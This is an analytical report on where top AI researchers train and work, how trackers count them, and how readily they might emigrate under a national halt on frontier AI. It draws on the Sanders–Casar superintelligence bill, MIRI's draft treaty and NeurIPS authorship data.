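# Where top AI researchers train and work, and how readily they could move if a country halted frontier AI

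## Why the location of researchers matters to a national halt

A national halt on frontier AI is a ban or pause that one or a few countries place on developing the most capable AI systems within their borders. Supporters think such systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, before anyone knows how to control them. But other countries could continue the work, and some researchers from the halting countries could move there to join it. How serious this problem is depends on where the researchers who can build these systems live, what they know that others don't, and how many would move.

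Building a frontier model takes chips, data, money and people. During training, a program processes huge amounts of text, code and images and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. At the frontier, this requires thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, ten thousand would cost about $300 million, not including the building and electricity. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its number of arithmetic operations (usually written FLOP), and proposals for a halt tend to set the legal limit as a number of these operations.

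Researchers' contribution is harder to measure, but it can also be expressed in computing operations. Research cited by Scher and colleagues found that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year because researchers keep finding better methods. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Google researchers published that design in 2017, so it was available to everyone. Labs keep private much of what they have learned since then, such as how to mix the data, which settings keep a very large run stable, and which promising ideas didn't work. *Frontier know-how* means this unpublished knowledge, which is needed to build a frontier model in addition to the published literature, chips and data.

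A *frontier lab* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leaders are American companies: Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, and Google. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, in Beijing, are some months behind. But a lab's staff may work outside its home country. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has its headquarters in London, so a halt that covered only American territory would miss some of Google's frontier staff even if nobody moved.

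### What a halt would forbid

Proposals for a halt differ on who stops, what they stop doing and for how long, and these differences affect the options of a researcher who wants to continue.

Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, individual countries would first adopt their own rules against superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything), then build enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty. *A Narrow Path*, the group's longer plan for dealing with extinction risk, includes a phase of measures meant to produce an international oversight system that does not collapse over time. In the next phase, called "Flourishing", scientists would work on measuring intelligence properly and on engineering AI that is safe by design.

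The sequence matters because researchers can move from a country that has halted to one that hasn't during the interval between the first national law and the treaty, and the length of that interval is unknown. But the later phase also needs skilled researchers, so a government that started funding that phase's research on the first day of its halt would give some of them a reason to stay.

The closest legislative proposal to a national halt is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It defines superintelligence,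 according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to file plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

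A further prohibition may affect the most people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that quotes the bill closely, points out that the bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, and that deployment inside a company counts. One of the six is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the frontier labs already have. If that reading is right, the halt would stop far more than the next big training run. Most of the technical staff at a frontier lab would lose their current work, so many more people would have a reason to leave.

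*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, does not mention researchers as a group. They appear only as "persons", who face up to 20 years in prison for violating or circumventing the ban or the pause, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary also does not address Americans who take the same work to another country. Its foreign provisions concern governments and goods. The United States would pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The word "fund" in the bill could still matter abroad. An American parent company that moved a project to London and kept paying for it would arguably be funding it. An engineer who resigned and took a job with a foreign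 company would raise the different legal question of how far American law applies to people who have left.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a much stricter text, the draft by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it an example of the kind of agreement that many people have asked for. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. The halt could last for decades.

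The draft also restricts research, which it acknowledges is controversial and "normally a bad idea". It does so because, if the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, permitted training runs would produce more capable models each year, until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. The coalition would therefore prohibit work that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

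This makes researchers themselves subject to verification, which they are not in the American summary. Scher and colleagues think such verification is feasible because few people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that remain legal, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, and say the checks should be non-invasive.

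The body of the draft does not bar researchers from emigrating. It relies instead on their having few places to go. The authors expect an American-Chinese coalition to attract nearly every other state. The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stay out, then sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary action to disrupt an AI project. A researcher who moved to a country outside the coalition would find it short of chips.

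The difference between MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations and the American pause's limit of 10^25 affects what researchers could lawfully do at home. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both are over MIRI's limit and under the American one. Under the American pause alone, a lab could go on training models of that size and improving its methods. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would after about two years achieve what 10^25 does today. Some researchers in the halting country could therefore keep doing work that adds to frontier know-how, although the precursor clause might well stop them anyway. MIRI's draft would prohibit this work, which would give the researchers it stops a stronger motive to leave if another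 country still allowed it.

### How much know-how, and how much of it could go

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Opponents of a one-country halt have estimates like these in mind. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

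Both figures are based on the current gap between developers and the staff each has now. Migration could change them in two ways. A Chinese or European lab that hired people from the halted American labs might need less than six months to catch up. It might also progress faster afterwards, which could matter more. It is unclear how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. With no leader to copy during that period, the pace would depend heavily on which researchers were still working and where they were.

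That leaves two things to estimate. How much frontier know-how would the halting country hold? And how much of it could leave?

Where researchers work is a question about a *stock*, the number in a place on a given date, while how readily they could move is a question about a *flow*, the number who enter or leave over a period. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers on 1 January, gains 100 during the year and loses 80. Its stock rises to 1,020, and its flows are 100 in and 80 out. A country with a large stock can have small or large flows, so we can infer little from where researchers work about how readily they would leave.

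Data on AI researchers usually sort them by *country of origin*, meaning the country where they earned their first university degree. This is a proxy for birthplace or nationality. Somebody who grew up in Hanoi, took a bachelor's degree in Beijing and now works in Seattle counts as Chinese. The label is a hint about where a person has ties, but it doesn't establish that they hold that country's passport, let alone that they would want to live there.

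*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing or by working beside others, and that is hard to pass on in writing. An engineer who has managed several large training runs may see from a small wobble in a graph that the current one is about to fail, and know which remedy to try first, without being able to write the manual. Such skill mostly moves with the engineer, while a thief can copy a file overnight, and this is the main reason to care about people as well as documents.

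### The order of the estimate

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

know-how gained abroad = people × know-how per person × share who leave × effectiveness after the move

The number of top AI researchers worldwide is uncertain, since the estimate of "thousands or tens of thousands" spans about a factor of ten. Conference trackers give more exact numbers, but they cover a broader group than the staff of frontier labs.

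The weights matter because know-how is uneven. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 researchers, 100 have worked on frontier training runs and count for ten units each, while the other 900 count for one each, making 1,900 units in total. Then 90 researchers leave, and each is half as effective in the new place. If all 90 come from the larger group, the destination gains 45 units, about 2% of the original country's total. If they all come from the frontier group, it gains 450 units, or about 24%. An estimate of how much know-how would move therefore has to account for which researchers leave, and can't just apply an average rate of leaving to everyone.

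The rate of leaving depends partly on law and partly on what frontier researchers want, which varies. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. People who sign public statements are not a representative sample, so their number can't be used to estimate the rate of leaving, but their endorsements do rule out the assumption that every researcher would rather emigrate than stop. The expected length of the halt probably matters too, since a researcher might wait out a year at home but not a decade.

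Researchers who move also lose effectiveness. They leave behind colleagues, code and a large supply of chips, and may be unable to replace any of them quickly. By 2026 they also leave behind the lab's own AI. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in November, as Reason reports, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate covers only one company and doesn't show how its researchers would perform with weaker tools. But if much of their output now depends on models that stay in the halting country, researchers who leave would be less useful to a foreign lab than their record at home suggests.

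The result of the multiplication is the destination's gain. The halting country doesn't lose the same amount, because the colleagues who stay still have most of the knowledge that the leavers take with them. If the country lifted the halt, it could start again from there, at least until those colleagues' skills faded or the frontier abroad moved past them.

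## Choosing whom to count and where to place them

Published counts of AI researchers in the United States differ by a factor of about sixteen. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 220,520 top AI authors and inventors there. Digital Science, a company with a large database of research publications, counts 14,000 active AI researchers, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Most of that gap must come from different definitions. Anyone estimating the effect of a halt therefore first has to decide who counts as a researcher, which country each one comes from and which country each one is in now.

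### Whom to count

Most trackers of top researchers count people whose papers were accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual meeting on AI research. They use NeurIPS because its reviewers have already selected the stronger papers. The think tank MacroPolo ran one such tracker for several years until it closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took over the series. NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats the researchers behind accepted papers as roughly the top 20% in AI.

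That label is loose because an acceptance rate describes papers, not people. A professor who gets one of five submissions accepted counts as an accepted author, and so does a student who ran a few experiments for that paper. MacroPolo's counts include current graduate students, many of whom have not yet chosen a country to work in. The conference also accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, up from 1,428 in 2019, so "top" now covers a much larger group.

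For studying a halt, the bigger problem is that the companies training frontier models publish less and less of what their staff know. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. It also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest systems. A count based on conference papers may therefore miss an engineer who keeps huge training runs going at one of these companies but hasn't written a paper in years, while fully counting a doctoral student who proved a theorem about small networks.

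Digital Science counts more broadly, using its Dimensions database to include everyone who actively publishes AI research. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) put the figure for China at 30,000 people, and sixteen months later 凤凰网 reported it as 51,000. Growth alone is unlikely to explain a 70% rise in that time, and Ellis doesn't say how much a person has to publish to be "active". The method doesn't depend on what one conference accepts, but it probably includes many people who apply existing AI methods to crops or X-rays and would add little to a lab training a frontier model.

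Counts based on professional profiles include even more people. LinkedIn, whose data appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts members as AI talent if they have listed at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. This includes data scientists. Zeki, the company behind the figure of 220,520, more strictly looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models, and combines this with their public career histories. It still finds 658,000 such people outside China, far more than could plausibly have frontier know-how.

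Profiles also go out of date. When a career history has no recent entry, Zeki assumes the person is still in their last known country. This makes the yearly totals steadier, but researchers who move without updating their profiles are still counted in the old country. During a halt, some of the people leaving would have good reason not to publicize their move, so Zeki could miss their departure.

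The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, written under President Biden, counted degrees instead of jobs. It classed 154 of 2,320 fields of study as relevant to AI hardware or software. Its economists reasoned that people change occupations, so a count of current AI workers understates what a country could call on. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but many of that year's 1,484 new doctors of computer science could do the same work. This approach suits a long halt, since a country that wanted to carry on could fill gaps from its own graduates without hiring foreigners. It is a poor guide to who could manage a frontier training run next month, and it misses people without degrees, such as the researchers OpenAI has hired straight out of high school.

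Staff lists come closest to covering the people a halt would affect. Labs don't publish complete ones, so outsiders piece them together, often from the author lists of technical papers. The Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, did this for DeepSeek and found 356 researchers, but had affiliation data for only 271. The count would also miss anyone whose name the company left off its papers.

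Lab staff are the right people to count, with conference authors as a substitute where no staff list exists. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, which falls within the range Scher and colleagues gave for the number of people able to do the restricted research. This doesn't confirm their estimate, because the two groups may only partly overlap.

### Where a researcher comes from

Trackers infer researchers' origin from their first degree because researchers rarely publish their nationality, but nearly all list their degrees. Most people also take their first degree in the country where they grew up. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, treat it as only a rough proxy. Adding graduate school and current employer gives a simple three-step career path, which MacroPolo (2019) was already recording for researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2018.

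The proxy misclassifies anyone who left their home country before university. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer vision researcher, grew up in Sichuan and took her first degree at Princeton, so a tracker would class her as American. Such cases aren't rare. The Council of Economic Advisers found that noncitizens earned 11% of the AI-related bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, though the share among future NeurIPS authors could be higher or lower.

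The country of a researcher's first degree is also a poor guide to nationality for people who settled abroad long ago and became citizens there. This matters when analysts use origin to predict the effect of a policy. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) calculated that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers if it rescinded the visas and immigration status of everyone from China. It assumed that everyone with a Chinese first degree would return to China. Some of them are presumably American citizens with no visa to rescind, and the 29% omits Chinese citizens who took their first degree in America.

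Data on origin can also produce a number that looks like yearly migration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) reports that the United States "saw a net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025. In its sample of about 10,000 people, 13% took their first degree in the United States and 34% work there, a difference of roughly 2,200 people. That nearly matches the reported gain, so the figure appears to be the net result of moves over whole careers within the sample, not arrivals in 2025.

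### Where a researcher is now

A tracker can place people by the site where they work or by their employer's headquarters. The two locations are usually the same for university researchers but often differ for employees of multinational companies, who include many frontier researchers.

A researcher at Google DeepMind in London is counted in the United Kingdom if a tracker goes by physical location, but in the United States if it treats the lab as part of Google and goes by the parent company's headquarters. Stanford HAI assigns organisations to countries by headquarters in its analysis of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, and it classes DeepMind's research under Google in its tallies of models by organisation. In a single report, MacroPolo used headquarters for its chart of researchers at American institutions and physical location for its chart of where Chinese-trained researchers had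 ended up, so combining the two charts would mix different populations.

Kaiming He's career shows how much the choice of rule can affect the count. According to 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a method now used in nearly all generative AI models. The paper counts as Chinese research if it is classified by the lab's location, but as American if it is classified by the company's headquarters. He now has a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a post at Google DeepMind, so a tracker that allows one employer per person must leave one out.

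Which rule to use depends on whom the law binds. Suppose an American company employs 1,000 frontier researchers, with 700 in California (400 of them American citizens) and 300 in London (60 of them American citizens), and a foreign company has a lab of 50 in Seattle (20 of them American citizens).

| What an American halt binds | Whom to count | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Everyone who works at a site in the United States | 750 |
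| Companies | Everyone who works for an American company, at any site | 1,000 |
| Citizens | Every American citizen, whatever the site or employer | 480 |

The choice also changes what leaving involves. If the law covers American companies' work abroad as well as work in the United States, the 300 people in London have to stop too, but they could resign and join a British company in the same city, which is a much smaller step than emigrating from California. A law that applied to American citizens abroad would cover 60 of the 300.

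No conference tracker can supply the count of citizens, because the country of a researcher's first degree is too crude a proxy for citizenship. Counting researchers by work site suits a halt that applies to a territory, while counting them by their employer's headquarters suits one that binds companies. The American bill described earlier has elements of both, because it also bars people from funding the forbidden work. For a law like that, it makes sense to count by site and list the overseas staff of domestic companies separately.

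### How the conference trackers sample

For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up all 675 of their authors. The sample is small because finding each person's degrees and employer is slow work. Every percentage therefore has a margin of error.

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of people sampled. MacroPolo found that 29% of authors had a first degree from China. With p = 0.29 and n = 675, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the true share probably lay between about 26% and 32%.

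The real margin of error is wider, because MacroPolo sampled papers rather than individuals. Co-authors often work in the same department and trained in the same country, so each additional author from a paper adds less information than a researcher sampled independently would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of authors per paper, about 3.9, and ρ measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). MacroPolo's summary doesn't give ρ, but if it were 0.5, the variance would be 2.4 times as large and the margin would grow to about 5.3 points. A change of four points between two samples of this size could then be due to chance.

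For 2025, the Carnegie Endowment used AI tools to process more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, a sample large enough that the margin of sampling error is only about one point. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the unrounded shares as 40.6% working in China and 34.2% in the United States. The gap is 6.4 points, with a margin of a little under two points.

But a large sample can still be biased, and the formula doesn't detect that. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the study used career histories that authors enter themselves on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. It traced only authors with a full history from first degree to current employer, so an author's chance of inclusion depended on having a complete profile. AI coding tools helped process the entries, and people checked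 the results.

A fairly small difference in how often authors complete their profiles could produce China's lead. If China and the United States had equal numbers of NeurIPS authors, but 44% of those in China had complete profiles compared with 37% of those in the United States, the sample would show China ahead by about the margin that the Carnegie Endowment reported.

Some evidence points to such a lean. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% had started out at universities in China, compared with the Carnegie Endowment's 57%. Chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap, because the margin of error on The Economist's figure is only about three points even if co-authors are as alike as assumed above. Chinese-trained authors may complete their profiles more often, or the two teams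 may have handled missing degrees differently.

If The Economist's share is right, we can reweight the larger sample to match it, assuming its authors are otherwise typical of their group. About 69% of the Chinese-trained authors work in China, so giving them less weight lowers China's share of workplaces to about 37%. The American share rises to at least 34.6%, or more if many of the Chinese-trained authors who left China went somewhere other than the United States. China's lead shrinks from six points to two at most, and could vanish, so it is safer to describe the two countries as roughly level at NeurIPS 2025 than to say China is ahead.

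MacroPolo's 2022 figures came from a small random sample, so part of any difference between the 2022 and 2025 figures may come from the new sampling method.

Sources differ even on which papers to count. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a ranking by a group called AI World that covers 5,290 accepted papers, about 500 fewer than the Carnegie Endowment counted. AI World ranks Tsinghua first and Google second, while Carnegie ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third.

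### Why the trackers disagree

The headline findings on which country has the most AI researchers look incompatible.

| Source | Who counts | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | People who have contributed to AI research, data collections or models | Zeki's career and research records for 21 countries, without China | United States 220,520, India 50,460 |
| Digital Science | "Active" AI researchers | Dimensions publication database | China 51,000, United States 14,000 |
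| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS 2025 authors with full career histories | OpenReview profiles | China 41%, United States 34% |

The American lead in the first row is the easiest to explain, because Zeki's data leave out China. Stanford HAI writes that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country". It notes the omission where the chapter introduces the data, some fifty pages after the claim, but repeats the claim in its online summary without the caveat. In the data, the United States has more than four times as many of these people as India, which ranks second among the countries covered. LinkedIn's figures can't supply the missing comparison, because they cover Hong Kong but not mainland China.

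Digital Science's count is much more lopsided, with more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Comparing that count with NeurIPS authorship raises doubts about what "active" means. If the Carnegie Endowment's shares hold for all 25,677 NeurIPS authors, about 8,800 work in the United States and 10,400 in China. Given Digital Science's totals, 63% of active AI researchers in the United States would have had a paper at this one conference in a single year, compared with 20% of those in China.

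The American percentage is implausibly high. One possible reason is that Digital Science requires a steady output of papers, which would exclude many NeurIPS authors who publish only occasionally, including people at companies. Another is that much Chinese AI research appears in other venues, so China has many active researchers who never submit to NeurIPS. Both may be true, and the second would make the 51,000 a poor measure of how many people work close to the frontier.

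A "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* on a website called archivemacropolo adds to the confusion, because it is not Carnegie's edition and contradicts it.

Leaving aside the American figure from data without China, the estimates differ mostly because some count a more selective group than others. China outnumbers the United States by 3.6 to 1 among everyone Digital Science regards as active. Among authors at one selective conference, the ratio is at most 1.2 to 1, and the two countries may be equal. Frontier labs select for skills that may never appear in a paper, so neither ratio can replace a count of their staff.

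## Reading the conference counts from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, more than five times as many NeurIPS authors worked in the United States as in China. By 2025 China had the larger share. The table shows the results for five places as percentages, with a dash for each missing figure. The *retention rate* is the share of researchers with a first degree from a place who now work there. Europe excludes Britain.

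| Measure | Conference and source | China | United States | Europe | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree | 2019, MacroPolo | 29 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| | 2022, MacroPolo | 47 | 18 | – | – | 2 |
| | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 46 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| | 2025, The Economist | 51 | 12 | – | – | – |
| Place of work | 2019, MacroPolo | 11 | 59 | 10 | – | – |
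| | 2022, MacroPolo | 28 | 42 | – | – | – |
| | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 27 | 46 | – | – | – |
| | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 41 | 34 | 7 | – | 5 |
| | 2025, The Economist | 37 | 32 | – | – | – |
| Retention rate | 2019, MacroPolo | 34 | about 90 | – | near 0 | – |
| | 2022, MacroPolo | – | – | – | about 20 | – |
| | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 57 | – | – | – | – |
| | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 69 | 89 | 60 | – | 77 |
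| | 2025, The Economist | 68 | – | – | – | – |

The headcounts behind the Carnegie Endowment's percentages appear in a Korean news report, 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). According to the report, the 2025 sample included 10,280 people, of whom 4,174 work in China and 3,514 in the United States. Some of MacroPolo's smaller entries come from China Banking News and The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

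MacroPolo and the Carnegie Endowment give different results for the 2022 conference. MacroPolo had 42% of authors working in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang report, while the Carnegie Endowment now gives 46%. Their figures for South Korea's share of first degrees also differ (2% and 4.8%), by more than rounding can explain. The Carnegie Endowment probably recalculated the older data under a different rule, perhaps for incomplete records. Between 2022 and 2025, the American share fell by eight points using MacroPolo's figure or twelve using the Carnegie Endowment's, while China's share rose by 13 points using either source.

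Changes of this size are too large to be chance. The Carnegie Endowment's 2022 data include 1,460 people with Chinese first degrees, or 46.3% of the total, which implies a sample of about 3,150 people. For a sample that large, the margin of error on the American share is about three percentage points, even if co-authors are very similar to one another.

The Economist's workplace figures for 2025 put China five points ahead, with 37% for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Reweighting the Carnegie Endowment's sample left a gap of at most two points. A sample of 600 papers can't settle the matter, because the margin of error on the gap is also about five points if co-authors are as alike as assumed earlier. But The Economist also counted lead authors for nearly all the accepted papers. Of these 5,763 people, 2,152 (37%) were in China and 1,810 (31%) were in the United States. Lead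 authors in AI are often students, so this count is better evidence about junior researchers than about the people who run large projects. Still, China was probably a few points ahead at NeurIPS 2025, and "roughly level" now looks slightly too generous to the United States.

For a halt, the combined American and Chinese share matters more than which country leads. An American halt would have covered about a third of the authors at the 2025 conference, and a joint halt with China about three-quarters (69% on The Economist's figures). The combined share was already 70% in 2019, so the American share has fallen by almost as much as China's has risen.

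### A smaller share of a larger conference

The American share of NeurIPS authors fell by 25 points from 2019 to 2025, but American output more than doubled because the conference grew. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If each country's share of papers roughly matched its share of authors, the United States produced the equivalent of about 840 papers in 2019, 1,240 in 2022 and 1,990 in 2025. China produced about 150, 720 and 2,360 in the same years.

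The US percentages fell mainly because China added researchers faster. The conference counts don't show researchers leaving the United States in large numbers, and Sheehan and Zhuang, in the one study that followed individuals, found that most stayed.

Two changes drove China's growth after 2022. More authors took their first degree there, and more of those graduates worked there. The number of Chinese-trained authors working in China, as a share of all authors, is

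share with a Chinese first degree × Chinese retention rate

which was 46.3% × 56.6% = 26.2% in 2022 and 57.4% × 68.7% = 39.4% in 2025, a rise of about 13 points. If only the first factor had changed, the result would have been 32.5%, a rise of six points. If only the retention rate had changed, it would have been 31.8%, also a rise of about six points. The remaining point comes from the two changes happening together.

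The increase in first degrees follows a big expansion of AI teaching in China. *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), citing Ruihan Huang, a lead author on MacroPolo's 2022 tracker, reports that China had some 2,000 AI degree programmes. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the higher retention to more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

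According to The Economist, top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Another three years of change at the pace the Carnegie Endowment found would leave China with 54% of authors and the United States with 22%. China would need to train about 68% of all authors and keep about 78% of them. This isn't impossible, since the United States keeps 89% of its own. But China's retention rate rose by 23 points between 2019 and 2022 and by only 12 in the next three years, so a straight-line projection probably overstates China's gains.

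### Where each country's researchers trained

The same multiplication shows where each country's workforce trained. In 2025, authors who took their first degree in China and had stayed or returned made up 39.4% of all authors, and everyone working in China made up 40.6%. In headcounts, 4,056 of the 4,174 people working in China (97%) took their first degree there, and the other 118 took theirs elsewhere.

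This figure covers only the first degree, so it includes people who took a doctorate in California or spent five years at Google before returning to China. It doesn't show that 97% of researchers in China have never worked abroad.

Most of the American workforce, by contrast, took their first degree abroad. Authors with an American first degree who work in the United States make up 13.3% × 88.7% = 11.8% of the sample, about a third of the 34.2% who work there. In headcounts, 1,214 took their first degree in the United States and 2,300 (65%) took it abroad. The share was similar in 2019, when MacroPolo reported that scientists with foreign first degrees produced two-thirds of the top-tier papers at American institutions.

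The mix within that foreign-trained group has changed, though. The next table splits authors working in the United States by where they earned their first degree, as percentages of all authors at the conference. The 2019 column uses Sheehan and Zhuang's shares, and the 2025 column uses the Carnegie Endowment's counts.

| First degree of authors working in the United States | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
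| United States | 18 | 12 |
| China | 16 | 12 |
| Everywhere else | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 59 | 34 |

Most of the American decline came from the last group. In 2019, Europeans and Indians each made up 11% of authors working in the United States, and people from many smaller sources made up another fifth. By 2025, these groups together made up 30% of the American total. Their number probably still rose, because the conference quadrupled in size, but much more slowly than the number of Chinese-trained authors.

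The two studies of the 2025 conference nearly agree on the share of researchers in the United States who took their first degree in China. The Carnegie Endowment's data include 5,903 people with Chinese first degrees, of whom 21.2%, or about 1,250, work in the United States. They make up 36% of the researchers in the data who work there. The Economist found roughly 35%, the same as the share with an American first degree.

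The sources disagree about 2022. The Asia Business Daily, reporting MacroPolo's results, gives the Chinese-trained share as 38%, just ahead of the American-trained share at 37%. The Carnegie Endowment's recalculated data imply about 32%. The Carnegie Endowment therefore reports a four-point rise between 2022 and 2025, whereas a comparison with MacroPolo's original result would show a two-point fall. The rise is weak evidence that the United States has become more attractive to Chinese-trained researchers. The current share of a little over a third is much better established.

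Two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors an American halt would cover earned their first degree in another country, compared with 3% of those a Chinese halt would cover. A first degree is only a rough sign of where someone has ties and could easily move. It misses Chinese-trained researchers who earned a doctorate abroad and could return to that country.

In 2020, MacroPolo calculated what would happen if every Chinese-trained researcher in the United States returned to China, though nobody expects all of them to go. With the 2019 counts, the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and China's number would more than double. With the 2025 counts, the United States would lose 36%, but China's number would grow by only 30% because it now has many more researchers of its own.

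### What "30 to 1" measures

The Carnegie Endowment reports a 30 to 1 balance of talent flows between the United States and China in 2025, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Many readers will take this to mean that 30 researchers moved from China to the United States for each one who moved the other way. The summary line of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) encourages that reading by comparing 30 Chinese researchers in the United States with one in China who "made the opposite journey".

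The ratio divides the number of people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States by the number with an American first degree who work in China. Both numbers are stocks, not counts of moves in a given year, so someone who left Beijing for graduate school in 1998 counts as much as someone who left in 2024.

The ratio also leaves out returnees. A researcher who took a first degree at Tsinghua, a doctorate in Pittsburgh and then a job in Beijing has moved in both directions, but counts only as a Chinese-trained researcher in China and appears on neither side of the ratio. Returns like this are the moves from the United States to China that would matter most in an American halt. Some of the people on the "1" side are presumably also Chinese citizens, who went to an American university at 18 and later returned.

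The ratio is a poor measure of movement. With about 1,250 people on one side and a ratio of 30 to 1, there are about 42 on the other. Suppose 300 of the 1,250 went back to China next year and nobody else moved. The ratio would fall to about 23 to 1. It would fall just as far if all 1,250 stayed put and 13 more people with American first degrees took jobs in China. The first change would be a serious loss for American labs, but the second would hardly be noticeable.

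The drop since 2022 may not mean much either. The Carnegie Endowment's 2022 data include about 464 Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies only about ten people in the comparison group. If the sample had happened to include six more people in that group, the 2022 ratio would have been 29 to 1.

What the ratio does establish is that far more Chinese-trained researchers have built careers in the United States than American-trained researchers have in China.

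### Researchers outside China and the United States

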